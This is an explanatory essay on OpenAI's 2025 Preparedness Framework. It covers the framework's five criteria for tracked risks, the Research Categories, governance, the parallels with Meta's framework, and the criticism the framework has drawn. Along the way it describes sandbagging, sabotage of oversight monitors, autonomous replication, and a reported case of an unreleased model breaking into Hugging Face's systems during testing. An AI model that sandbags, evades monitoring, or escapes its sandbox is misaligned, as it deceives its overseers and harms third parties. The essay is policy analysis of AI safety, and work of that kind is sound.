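# OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which AI risks to track: the 2025 Preparedness Framework

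## The Preparedness Framework and what it means for a risk to be tracked

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for dealing with abilities of advanced AI models that could lead to very large harms. Under it, the company decides which abilities to watch, tests new models for them, and holds a model back if the available protections are inadequate for its abilities. OpenAI published a first version, marked as a beta, in December 2023. The version now in force, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is labeled "Version 2" and dated 15 April 2025. It added a test for deciding which abilities belong on the list. The risk that an ability creates must meet all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

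A company safety framework sets out in advance what dangerous things a model might be able to do, how the company will check, and what it will do if a model can do them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, and OpenAI acknowledges that both influenced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. These policies began as voluntary undertakings. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) presents the Preparedness Framework as part of the company's progress on pledges from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI writes the policy, applies it to its own models and can amend it. California and EU laws now cover some of the same matters. OpenAI addresses those laws in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), but maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

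### From the beta to version 2

OpenAI outlined the policy in October 2023 as its Risk-Informed Development Policy. It planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and was setting up a team called Preparedness to do the work. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) kept these categories and added nuclear and radiological threats to the chemical and biological ones, a group abbreviated as CBRN. Cybersecurity meant the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Model autonomy covered acting over many steps without supervision, acquiring resources, self-copying, and research on AI itself.

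Each category in the beta had four levels of risk, from low to critical. OpenAI committed to scoring its models before and after applying protections, which it called mitigations. It would release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or below, and develop a model further only if that score was high or below.

The beta had no rule for adding a risk to the list. OpenAI said the four categories came from trying to find the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It grouped the risks as it did for practical reasons, for example because specialists could design tests and protections for one field at a time. It acknowledged that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", and expected that the list would probably have to grow.

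Sixteen months later, the list had shrunk from four categories to three. OpenAI kept cybersecurity intact, split up CBRN and model autonomy, and moved persuasion out of the framework. Version 2 no longer has a separate section on the search for unknown unknowns. Instead, it calls for a review of the categories periodically or when OpenAI learns something significant. The table shows where each risk went. A Tracked Category meets the five criteria. A Research Category does not meet them but could still contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to studying it.

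| Risk | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research Category |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked Category |
| AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked Category |
| Long-range autonomy (long sequences of harmful action without human direction) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Category |
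| Autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself, gaining resources) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Category |
| Undermining safeguards (deception, sabotage of oversight) | No category of its own; deception tests fell under persuasion | Research Category |
| Sandbagging (performing differently on a safety test than in real use) | No category of its own | Research Category |
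| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |

### How version 2 works

OpenAI starts with what it calls a holistic risk assessment. It draws on its own research and, where it thinks fit, on academics, specialists in the relevant field, the industry's Frontier Model Forum and the US government. If OpenAI concludes that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to make that capability a Tracked Category or a Research Category, but the wording does not require it to do so.

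A footnote on the first page of version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI set this threshold high on purpose because it has other safety measures for lesser harms and wants the worst risks to receive attention in proportion to their size. A model that helped a fraudster steal ten million dollars, for example, would fall under those other measures. The footnote gives no period within which the deaths or losses must occur, so a slow harm could in principle qualify as severe, though the fifth criterion does consider timing.

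For each Tracked Category, OpenAI then writes a threat model that describes who or what could cause the harm, by what steps, and what the AI system adds. From this it derives two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical when they open a qualitatively new route "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

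The two thresholds also differ in when safeguards must be in place. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, along with security controls during development. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 the company had not yet specified Critical-level safeguards, so for all three Tracked Categories it wrote that it would halt further development until it had. OpenAI dropped the beta's low and medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work.

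OpenAI tests what it calls covered deployments. These include every frontier model it plans to release; agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff will use them; and major changes to the terms of access to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Each covered model goes through automated tests, or "scalable evaluations". OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives" may follow, in which experts probe the model, outside evaluators examine it or researchers run laboratory studies.

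OpenAI wants to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so it aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, but no score alone determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs all the evidence and can conclude that it has, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive.

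A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate sources of danger. A misaligned model is one that causes the harm on its own, without anyone intending it. Refusals, usage monitoring and restricting access to trusted customers guard against malicious users, while oversight of the model's actions and limits on its access to the internet or files guard against misalignment.

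In the beta, OpenAI planned to show that its protections worked by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". Under Version 2, it assesses each safeguard separately. Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

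### What a Tracked Category obtains

The thresholds, the tests at each covered deployment and the duty to hold a model back all apply to Tracked Categories. Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds, and OpenAI has not promised to withhold a model solely because it reaches a certain level of capability in one. For these categories, OpenAI commits to developing the threat models, improving the science of measurement, and sharing summaries of its findings "where feasible". The SAG receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, but it does not promise to publish results for each Research Category.

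OpenAI may place a capability in a Research Category because nobody can yet measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the protections on which the Tracked Categories rely. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is an example of the second kind because it injures nobody directly but could conceal a dangerous ability in biology. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". The division therefore partly reflects how far the science of testing has come, and placing a capability in a Research Category does not mean that OpenAI has found the danger to be small.

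Capabilities in the Research Categories can still affect a release through a Tracked Category. Under long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI's listed response is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model reaches High in cybersecurity. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI would test it in a way that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper estimate of its true ability. The framework calls each of these a "Potential response", so it is hard to tell how firmly OpenAI is committed to them. Persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI handles it through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

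### Who decides

The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework. It approves the threat models, reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and recommends whether to deploy, test further or strengthen the protections. It cannot stop a release, because OpenAI's leadership, defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying its recommendation.

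The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework itself go through the same process, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and the CEO decides, so the people who apply the five criteria can also change them.

Version 2 gives third parties a smaller and less certain role than the beta did. In the beta, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when leadership or the board asked. Under version 2, the company works with outside evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

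### The announced rewrite

OpenAI said in version 2 that it would review the framework at least once a year and that it expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not update it in time. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* disclosed that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework.

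Between those dates, OpenAI announced a revision, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. In the press, Constantin (2026) used a stronger word, reporting in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the document and that most of it dated from December 2023. That date fits some of the thresholds, whose wording has changed little since the beta, but the five criteria, the Research Categories and the current two-level scheme all date from April 2025.

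The measures in the August post concern how OpenAI trains and tests its models. They include automated monitoring of model activity, stronger isolation of the computers where models run code, and requiring more evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The post does not propose adding or dropping a category or changing any of the five criteria.

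OpenAI had not replaced version 2 by early December 2026, though it had published several things that might contribute to a replacement. At the end of September it issued guidelines for safer reinforcement learning and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

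Around 1 December, CEO Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems should surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggested gauging capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds would apply to a model's general ability, whereas those in version 2 apply to particular dangers such as weapons or hacking. The proposal leaves the criteria and categories of April 2025 unchanged.

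## OpenAI's case for a narrow test, and what each criterion requires

OpenAI's argument for tracking only a few risks starts from the belief, stated at the opening of version 2's introduction, that a "limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI doesn't say how many capabilities it means and cites no evidence for the belief. If the belief is right, a developer does best to identify those capabilities early, study them closely and have protections ready before its models acquire them. OpenAI uses the five criteria to identify them.

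### Why keep the list short

Part of the argument is about workload. Every Tracked Category commits OpenAI to continuing work on tests and safeguards, and in April 2025 it expected this work to become harder. Until then, it wrote, its models had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It now believed it was "on the cusp" of systems that could do new science and act more independently. Safety would then depend on effective safeguards, which needed planning across the whole company. Advances in reasoning were also letting OpenAI release better models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A long list would have spread the same specialists over more risks when each risk needed more attention.

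Meta (2025) gave a similar reason in its Frontier AI Framework, on which OpenAI partly modeled its criteria. Meta wanted to focus on the most urgent catastrophic outcomes rather than "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never plausibly present. It also wanted to avoid holding back models that posed no catastrophic risk and could do a great deal of good. OpenAI shares this concern about benefits, and in its announcement of version 2 it predicted that some of AI's most transformative benefits would come from science, engineering and research, and that the capabilities it tracks would contribute to them. Each extra category could restrict more of a model's useful abilities.

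Nuclear energy, finance and national security all distinguish risks that ordinary management can handle from risks that need exceptional precautions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Meta belong, cites these fields in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A developer that treated every harm as exceptional would lose the distinction between the two kinds of risk, but it needs to treat some harms that way to have a plan for those it cannot correct afterwards.

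OpenAI could also have argued that a short list makes its promises more credible. The company is probably more likely to hold back a finished product over a handful of extreme dangers than over dozens of lesser ones. The published criteria in version 2 also let critics argue about which criterion an excluded risk supposedly fails, whereas under the beta they could say only that OpenAI should have included it.

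### How the criteria fit together

OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if it "creates a risk that meets five criteria". One such risk is enough, even if most of the harms in the same area fail the test, so OpenAI can leave a capability off the list only if it concludes that every risk it knows of in that area fails at least one criterion. The qualifying risk must meet all five by itself. If a capability creates only two harms, one severe but impossible to measure and the other easy to measure but minor, it stays off the list.

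A risk must meet all five criteria to qualify. One that might kill a million people does not qualify if nobody can build a test for the relevant capability, however clearly it meets the other four.

The five criteria also set no minimum likelihood, although a conventional risk assessment considers both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether severe harm could actually occur in a particular deployment with the safeguards in place. A practical reason for waiting is that AI developers have little history from which to estimate likelihood. Nuclear engineers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, can often estimate risk from the historical failure rates of components. AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do have often come from consulting experts.

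### Plausible and severe

A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm "enabled by frontier AI" in the capability area. They must be able to set out the steps from the model to the deaths or losses, and the model must contribute to them. The harm need not have happened before, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The Frontier Model Forum holds that a pathway can be credible even if the harm is unlikely, though it warns developers against becoming too speculative.

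A general fear that a very intelligent system might wreck the economy would fail this criterion, because it doesn't specify the steps that would lead there. A disaster to which AI contributes nothing would fail too. The criterion also rules out the beta framework's "unknown unknowns", because a danger can be listed only after someone has worked out how it would happen.

A risk is severe if there is "a plausible threat model within the capability area that would create severe harm". In Version 2, OpenAI set the threshold for casualties at thousands of people, whereas in the beta it had written only of "many individuals". The economic threshold remained hundreds of billions of dollars.

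OpenAI's economic threshold is high by outside standards. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's threshold for casualties is close to the British one, but its threshold for economic damage is roughly ten times as high. If 2,000 casualties and $200 billion are the lowest figures that fit OpenAI's wording, one casualty counts the same as $100 million. OpenAI does not specify whether the losses must come from one event or may accumulate over many. This matters for a crime like fraud, because 20,000 thefts of $10 million each would also total $200 billion.

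It is hard to think of a risk that meets only one of these two criteria. A single ten-million-dollar fraud is too small to be severe, and it also fails the plausibility criterion, which requires a causal pathway to a *severe* harm. A catastrophe with no known pathway isn't plausible, and it also fails the severity criterion, which requires a plausible threat model that would include the pathway. At most, the two criteria might give different results in a narrow set of cases where someone can sketch a pathway to disaster but doesn't yet know who would follow it or exactly what the AI would add. OpenAI could then call the pathway plausible but find the threat model too immature.

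OpenAI probably intended one criterion to be about cause and the other about size, which would make them separate requirements. As worded, though, the five criteria amount to roughly four independent requirements. The number matters when reviewers are unsure, because modest doubts about each requirement add up quickly. If reviewers were 90 percent confident that a risk met each criterion, and their doubts were unrelated, they would be only 59 percent confident that it met all five, or 66 percent if there were really four. OpenAI does not prescribe this calculation.

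### Measurable

OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if the company "can construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm. Under this wording, the tests need not exist yet, so OpenAI could track a new danger as soon as it knew how to build a suitable test. The announcement of version 2 was slightly stricter, describing Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations.

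The "closely track" requirement is harder to meet. Developers can't measure a catastrophe directly, so they have to find tasks on which better performance means greater danger. For biological weapons, OpenAI's example is a set of tests that experts designed around five stages, from the initial idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. A general science quiz would be a poor substitute, because a model could improve its score without becoming more useful to an attacker.

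OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. High precision means that most of the models a test flags have crossed the threshold, and high recall means that the test misses few of the models that have. The framework depends on tests that come reasonably close to this. If OpenAI tracked a capability that it could not measure, it might set a High threshold and promise safeguards once a model reached it, but nobody would know when those safeguards were required.

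The criterion covers what a model can do but not what it tends to do. This makes sense for misuse, where the attacker supplies the intention and the model supplies only the skill. But when a model might cause harm on its own, the risk also depends on its tendencies. For example, two models might be equally good at sabotaging the software that monitors them, but one never does it and the other does it in one task out of a hundred. A test of ability would give them the same score, although only the second is dangerous in practice.

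OpenAI recognizes the distinction elsewhere in version 2, for example by defining sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in terms of both "ability and propensity". Under the measurable criterion, a test of ability could still set an upper limit on such a risk, because a model that cannot sabotage its monitors will not do so. A low score would therefore be reassuring, but a high score would not show whether the model would ever use the ability, so the test would have high recall but poor precision. OpenAI has to judge whether such a test tracks the danger "closely".

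Meta now measures both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier policy in April 2026, states that a model's theoretical ability to contribute to a threat does not by itself indicate whether it is likely to do so once deployed. For models that reach certain levels of ability, the framework also gives illustrative limits on behavior, including a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. Meta says it may revise these limits. They show that a developer can set numerical limits on tendencies, although a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

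### Net new

A risk is net new if its outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and without frontier AI. The description can include the scale of the harm, who causes it and how much it costs them, and a change in any one of these is enough. For example, if only a state laboratory could once produce a certain poison and a model now enables a hobbyist to produce it, the risk is net new because the actor has changed. An old crime can also become net new if AI makes it far cheaper or lets one gang reach a million victims instead of a hundred.

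A category must meet the net new criterion even though its High threshold concerns existing routes to severe harm. These requirements are compatible only because more of an old harm, or the same harm caused by less capable people, can count as new. "New" therefore has a weaker meaning in this criterion than in the Critical threshold.

Whether a risk meets this criterion depends on how finely the threat model describes the outcome. A poisoning that kills 5,000 people may have been possible for decades, but perhaps not one carried out by a hobbyist. Read literally, the criterion would be met by an AI that made the attack one dollar cheaper, because nobody could previously have caused the harm at exactly that price. OpenAI surely does not mean this, but the criterion sets no minimum improvement. The word "significantly" appears only later, in the definition of the High threshold.

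OpenAI compares the outcome with what people could do without frontier AI, using tools "available as of 2021". It does not explain why it chose 2021, which was the year before it released ChatGPT. The fixed date prevents OpenAI from arguing that a new model adds nothing because an older AI model already gives the same help. Excluding frontier AI would not be enough to rule out that argument, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 might look like an ordinary existing tool two years later.

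Suppose that each new model cuts the cost of an attack by 20 percent, and that a developer counts only cuts of more than half as significant. If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, it will never find a significant change. If it compares each model with the original cost, it will find one at the fourth model, when the total reduction reaches 59 percent. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep" and sees it as a danger of moving baselines.

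A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. According to the Forum, it can handicap a careful developer if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it does not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. By June 2025, developers had chosen different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including AI models with openly published weights. OpenAI combines the two approaches. It excludes other AI models from the comparison when it chooses categories, but it can consider them when it decides how strong its safeguards must be.

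OpenAI's wording doesn't settle which baseline applies when technology other than AI has improved since 2021. The criterion refers to what people can "currently" do with existing tools, and it mentions 2021 only as an example, after "e.g." Suppose a cheap laboratory instrument containing no AI went on sale in 2025 and made an attack possible for amateurs. The attack would be net new compared with what people could do in 2021, but not compared with what they can do with today's tools, because amateurs would no longer need frontier AI to carry it out.

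### Instantaneous or irremediable

The last criterion requires that, once the outcome occurs, its severe harms are "immediately felt" or are inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy them. It therefore excludes only harms that are delayed and can feasibly be remedied.

| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm felt immediately | Meets the criterion | Meets the criterion |
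| Harm felt gradually | Fails | Meets the criterion |

This follows from OpenAI's purpose of finding risks it must prepare for in advance. If a harm develops slowly and people can repair it, a developer can notice it after release, change or withdraw the model, and limit the damage. A response to a sudden harm comes too late, and an early warning may not help if the harm has no remedy. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar explanation and adds that such risks often show few warning signs before they take full effect.

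OpenAI does not define "immediately". Time is measured from when the outcome is realized, so a plot that took three years to prepare could still cause instantaneous harm. But it is not always obvious what counts as the outcome. If terrorists release a disease that kills people over the following six months, the harm is gradual if the outcome is the release, but immediate by definition if the outcome is the deaths. People therefore have to define the outcome in a threat model before they can apply the criterion.

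"Irremediable" is similarly ambiguous. If a remedy has to undo the harm, every risk of mass death would meet the criterion, because death cannot be reversed. The criterion would then exclude only economic losses and some injuries. OpenAI's wording better fits a reading in which a remedy only has to prevent the remaining deaths after the outcome has begun. It describes the harm as "inevitable" for lack of a remedy, and only future harm can be inevitable. On this reading, a slow epidemic would not meet the criterion if doctors had an effective treatment and could distribute it in time.

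The word "feasible" adds a judgment about resources and time. A vaccine that takes five years to develop is little use against a disease that spreads in five months. A repair that costs more than the damage may be technically possible but not feasible. Whether a remedy is feasible could also change without any change in the AI model, for example if a government stockpiled a treatment.

### What OpenAI took from Meta

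Version 2 appeared ten weeks after Meta published its framework, and OpenAI notes that Meta's document informed the criteria "in part". All four of Meta's criteria reappear in OpenAI's test, one of them almost word for word. Meta kept all four in its 2026 framework.

| Criterion | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | A causal pathway that Meta can identify, with at least one threat scenario that it can simulate | A causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Unchanged |
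| Measurable | None | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | None |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects, with no figures | A plausible threat model for harm above OpenAI's numerical threshold | Unchanged |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools | The same comparison, using tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI | The same comparison, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI |
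| Instantaneous or irremediable | Effects felt immediately, or inevitable for lack of feasible remedies | Nearly identical wording | Unchanged |

OpenAI's main addition was "measurable". Meta had already required that a plausible risk have a scenario the company can simulate, so that its decisions would rest on evidence. OpenAI dropped simulation from "plausible" and made testing a separate criterion. Instead of simulating part of the route to harm, OpenAI's developers must be able to measure abilities that increase as the danger does, which is a slightly different requirement.

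Meta applies a version of the criterion OpenAI added but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't list it. In its 2026 framework, Meta describes radiological and nuclear risks, among others, as "emerging" and sets them aside because the methods for evaluating them are too undeveloped. A risk can therefore meet all four of Meta's published criteria and still be left off the main list because there is no good test for it.

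OpenAI's other important change was to the baseline for "net new". Meta's 2025 wording referred only to existing tools and resources, which the Frontier Model Forum understood to include other frontier models. A company using that baseline could defend releasing a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI ruled this out at the stage of choosing categories. Meta made a similar change in 2026 but has not carried it through completely. In its uplift studies, which compare people using a new model with people who lack it, the comparison group may still use existing AI models.

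The borrowing from Meta also explains why some of OpenAI's criteria refer to a capability area and others to an outcome. Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent, then looks for capabilities that could produce them. It believes that outcomes are a more durable basis for a policy, because capabilities keep changing, and that looking at a capability alone can make the risk seem greater than it is. OpenAI builds its categories around capabilities, so its criteria for "plausible" and "severe" refer to a capability area. But the two criteria that follow Meta most closely, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", still refer to an outcome. To apply all five, OpenAI has to pick a particular outcome within the capability area and test that.

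The Frontier Model Forum's report, published two months after version 2, lists four features that make a risk suitable for this kind of framework. Frontier AI should increase the risk beyond what existing tools allow; the harm should be severe and large in scale; there should be a credible pathway to it; and its effects should be instantaneous or potentially irreversible. These closely match Meta's four criteria and, like them, leave out measurability. The resemblance shows that the major developers have converged on similar ideas, but it is weak evidence that the ideas are right, because the Forum was describing its own members' frameworks, including those of Meta and OpenAI.

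Companies with similar criteria can still produce different lists. In 2026, Meta added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, as a full risk domain without changing any criterion except the baseline. It looked for failures it could identify and measure, such as losing the ability to monitor a system, and assumed that these would eventually lead to catastrophe. OpenAI had placed several closely related risks in its Research Categories a year earlier. The results differed because the companies described the risk differently before applying the test.

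### An invented example

All the facts and figures in this example are invented. In 2021, attacking the safety systems of a certain kind of chemical plant took ten specialists and five million dollars. Now a single novice with a frontier AI model can do it for 50,000 dollars. If the attack succeeds, gas escapes during the night and kills 3,000 people in the nearby town before morning.

The risk is plausible because OpenAI can trace the steps. The novice asks the model for help, the model supplies the knowledge that the ten specialists used to provide, the safety systems fail and the gas reaches the town. The pathway would exist even if only one novice in a thousand would succeed. These steps also form a threat model, and 3,000 deaths fall within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the risk also meets the second of these overlapping criteria.

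To find out whether the risk is measurable, OpenAI could build a replica of the plant's control system and count how many novices can disable it with a model's help. If one, six and then twenty out of fifty novices succeeded with three successive models, the results would closely track the danger. A chemistry exam would not be a suitable test if the models' scores on it rose while the novices got no better at disabling the replica.

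The risk is net new because a single novice could carry out the attack for 50,000 dollars. If it were described only as "an attack on the plant that kills 3,000 people", it would fail this criterion, because the specialists could already do that in 2021. The scale may also have changed, since the five million dollars that used to pay for one attack would now pay for a hundred, although an attacker would still need people willing to carry them out. The deaths occur within hours, so the harm is immediate and OpenAI need not consider whether a remedy exists.

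The risk would fail the test if a printed manual already on sale in 2021 had enabled a novice to carry out the same attack for the same 50,000 dollars. The attack would still kill 3,000 people in one night, and OpenAI could still trace the steps and test its models on the replica, but the outcome would no longer be net new by actor, cost or scale. OpenAI would not track the capability because of this attack, though it might because of another.

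Whether the attack is net new also depends on when the manual came out. If it first went on sale in 2024, the attack is net new compared with what was possible in 2021, but not compared with what today's tools allow. If there had been no manual but a rival company's AI model had provided the same help in 2024, the attack would still be net new, because a novice in 2021 could not have carried it out without AI.

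The original attack would need a larger change to fail because of its timing. If the gas did its damage over ten years, the harm would no longer be immediate, but the risk would still pass if doctors could not treat the people exposed. It would fail only if the harm were slow and treatment could reach them in time.

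## The case against: too narrow, and too much left to judgment

Critics say the five criteria leave out dangers that nobody can yet describe or measure, and that their wording leaves OpenAI free to reach almost any result. These complaints are in tension, because watching for vague dangers takes more judgment than a binding rule would allow. A critic who makes both has to explain who should exercise that judgment.

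### Dangers that nobody has named

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He thinks a developer that defends only against moves it can describe in detail will fail once its models know more than the people listing those moves. He accepts that the approach can work for models whose actions people can anticipate. But he expects it to fail for superhuman systems, and he considers preparing for them the most important purpose of such a policy.

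The "plausible" criterion requires an identifiable pathway to harm, so it would exclude harms that people can predict without knowing how they will happen. A beginner at chess, for example, can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them.

Requiring a danger to meet all five criteria makes the problem worse. Suppose one danger has a 10 percent chance of killing 3,000 people, and researchers have a good test for it. Another has a 1 percent chance of killing three million, but nobody knows how to test for it. The expected toll is 300 deaths for the first and 30,000 for the second, yet OpenAI would track only the first.

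Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, point out that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. This is most convincing for "measurable", because the lack of a test reflects the state of research and doesn't make a danger smaller. It is weaker for "net new", because a developer can reasonably focus on what its models add, and OpenAI already counts an old harm as new if AI increases its scale. On "instantaneous or irremediable", Mowshowitz concedes that there is good reason to exclude a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but he doubts that they would always recognize it and act, and gives persuasion as his example.

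OpenAI defends the "measurable" criterion on practical grounds, because without a test nobody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz would still track risks that can't be measured yet, judge them qualitatively for now, and treat a suspected High capability as High. At a minimum, he wants OpenAI to write High and Critical thresholds for the Research Categories before it knows how to measure them.

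OpenAI has since acted on this kind of uncertainty, when it warned about Astra before it had the evidence to call the model Critical. But cybersecurity already had written thresholds, so it was clear what OpenAI could not rule out. The Research Categories have no such thresholds, so writing them is the most useful of Mowshowitz's suggestions.

### The lost search for "unknown unknowns"

In the beta, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns," which partly covered dangers that nobody had named. Version 2 has no equivalent. The word "unknown" appears in it once, in a passage about testing the security of OpenAI's own computer systems. The removal is not among the twelve entries in the change log.

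Two procedures in version 2 come close to a search for new kinds of danger. OpenAI could include such a search in its holistic risk assessment, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly, but this helps only after someone has noticed the risk.

Critics disagree about how much this matters. Mowshowitz considers it a serious loss, because the old approach let OpenAI treat dangers as a threat before identifying them. When he once rated GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, on the beta's scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), he gave it 2.2 for unknown unknowns, higher than for any of the four named categories. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), is glad the category is gone. He writes that it "never made sense" and that OpenAI ignored it.

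Each of them has a point. A score for cybersecurity can rest on hacking tasks, but it is hard to see what evidence would justify raising a score for unnamed dangers from 2.2 to 2.5. A search is more practical, because OpenAI could pay a few people to look for new routes to disaster and publish what they found without scoring anything. When OpenAI dropped the score, it also dropped the search, which was the useful part.

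OpenAI also relies on lists when it chooses safeguards. It aims to show that its protections address all "plausible known vectors" of severe harm, meaning the routes that someone has already thought of. Mowshowitz objects that this assumes people can list the risks and deal with each in turn. A capable system might find an unlisted route that no safeguard was designed to block.

The biggest incident so far, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, supports this objection less than it might seem to. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had warned in the cybersecurity section of version 2 that models able to act autonomously might bypass its sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other computers) and its monitoring. OpenAI had identified the danger but failed to contain it. One incident can't settle the matter, though, because a list will always look better when judged by dangers it includes.

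### How far OpenAI's other work fills the gap

OpenAI can answer that the Tracked Categories are only part of its safety work. It studies less mature risks as Research Categories, reviews its lists, and handles many other harms outside the framework.

The Research Categories partly answer this criticism by covering sandbagging, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards, which are among the dangers that worry Mowshowitz most. Stein-Perlman says that having them "seems good", although he doubts that OpenAI has a plan for models that undermine safeguards. But every Research Category has a name and a description, so the categories don't cover dangers that no one has yet named or described.

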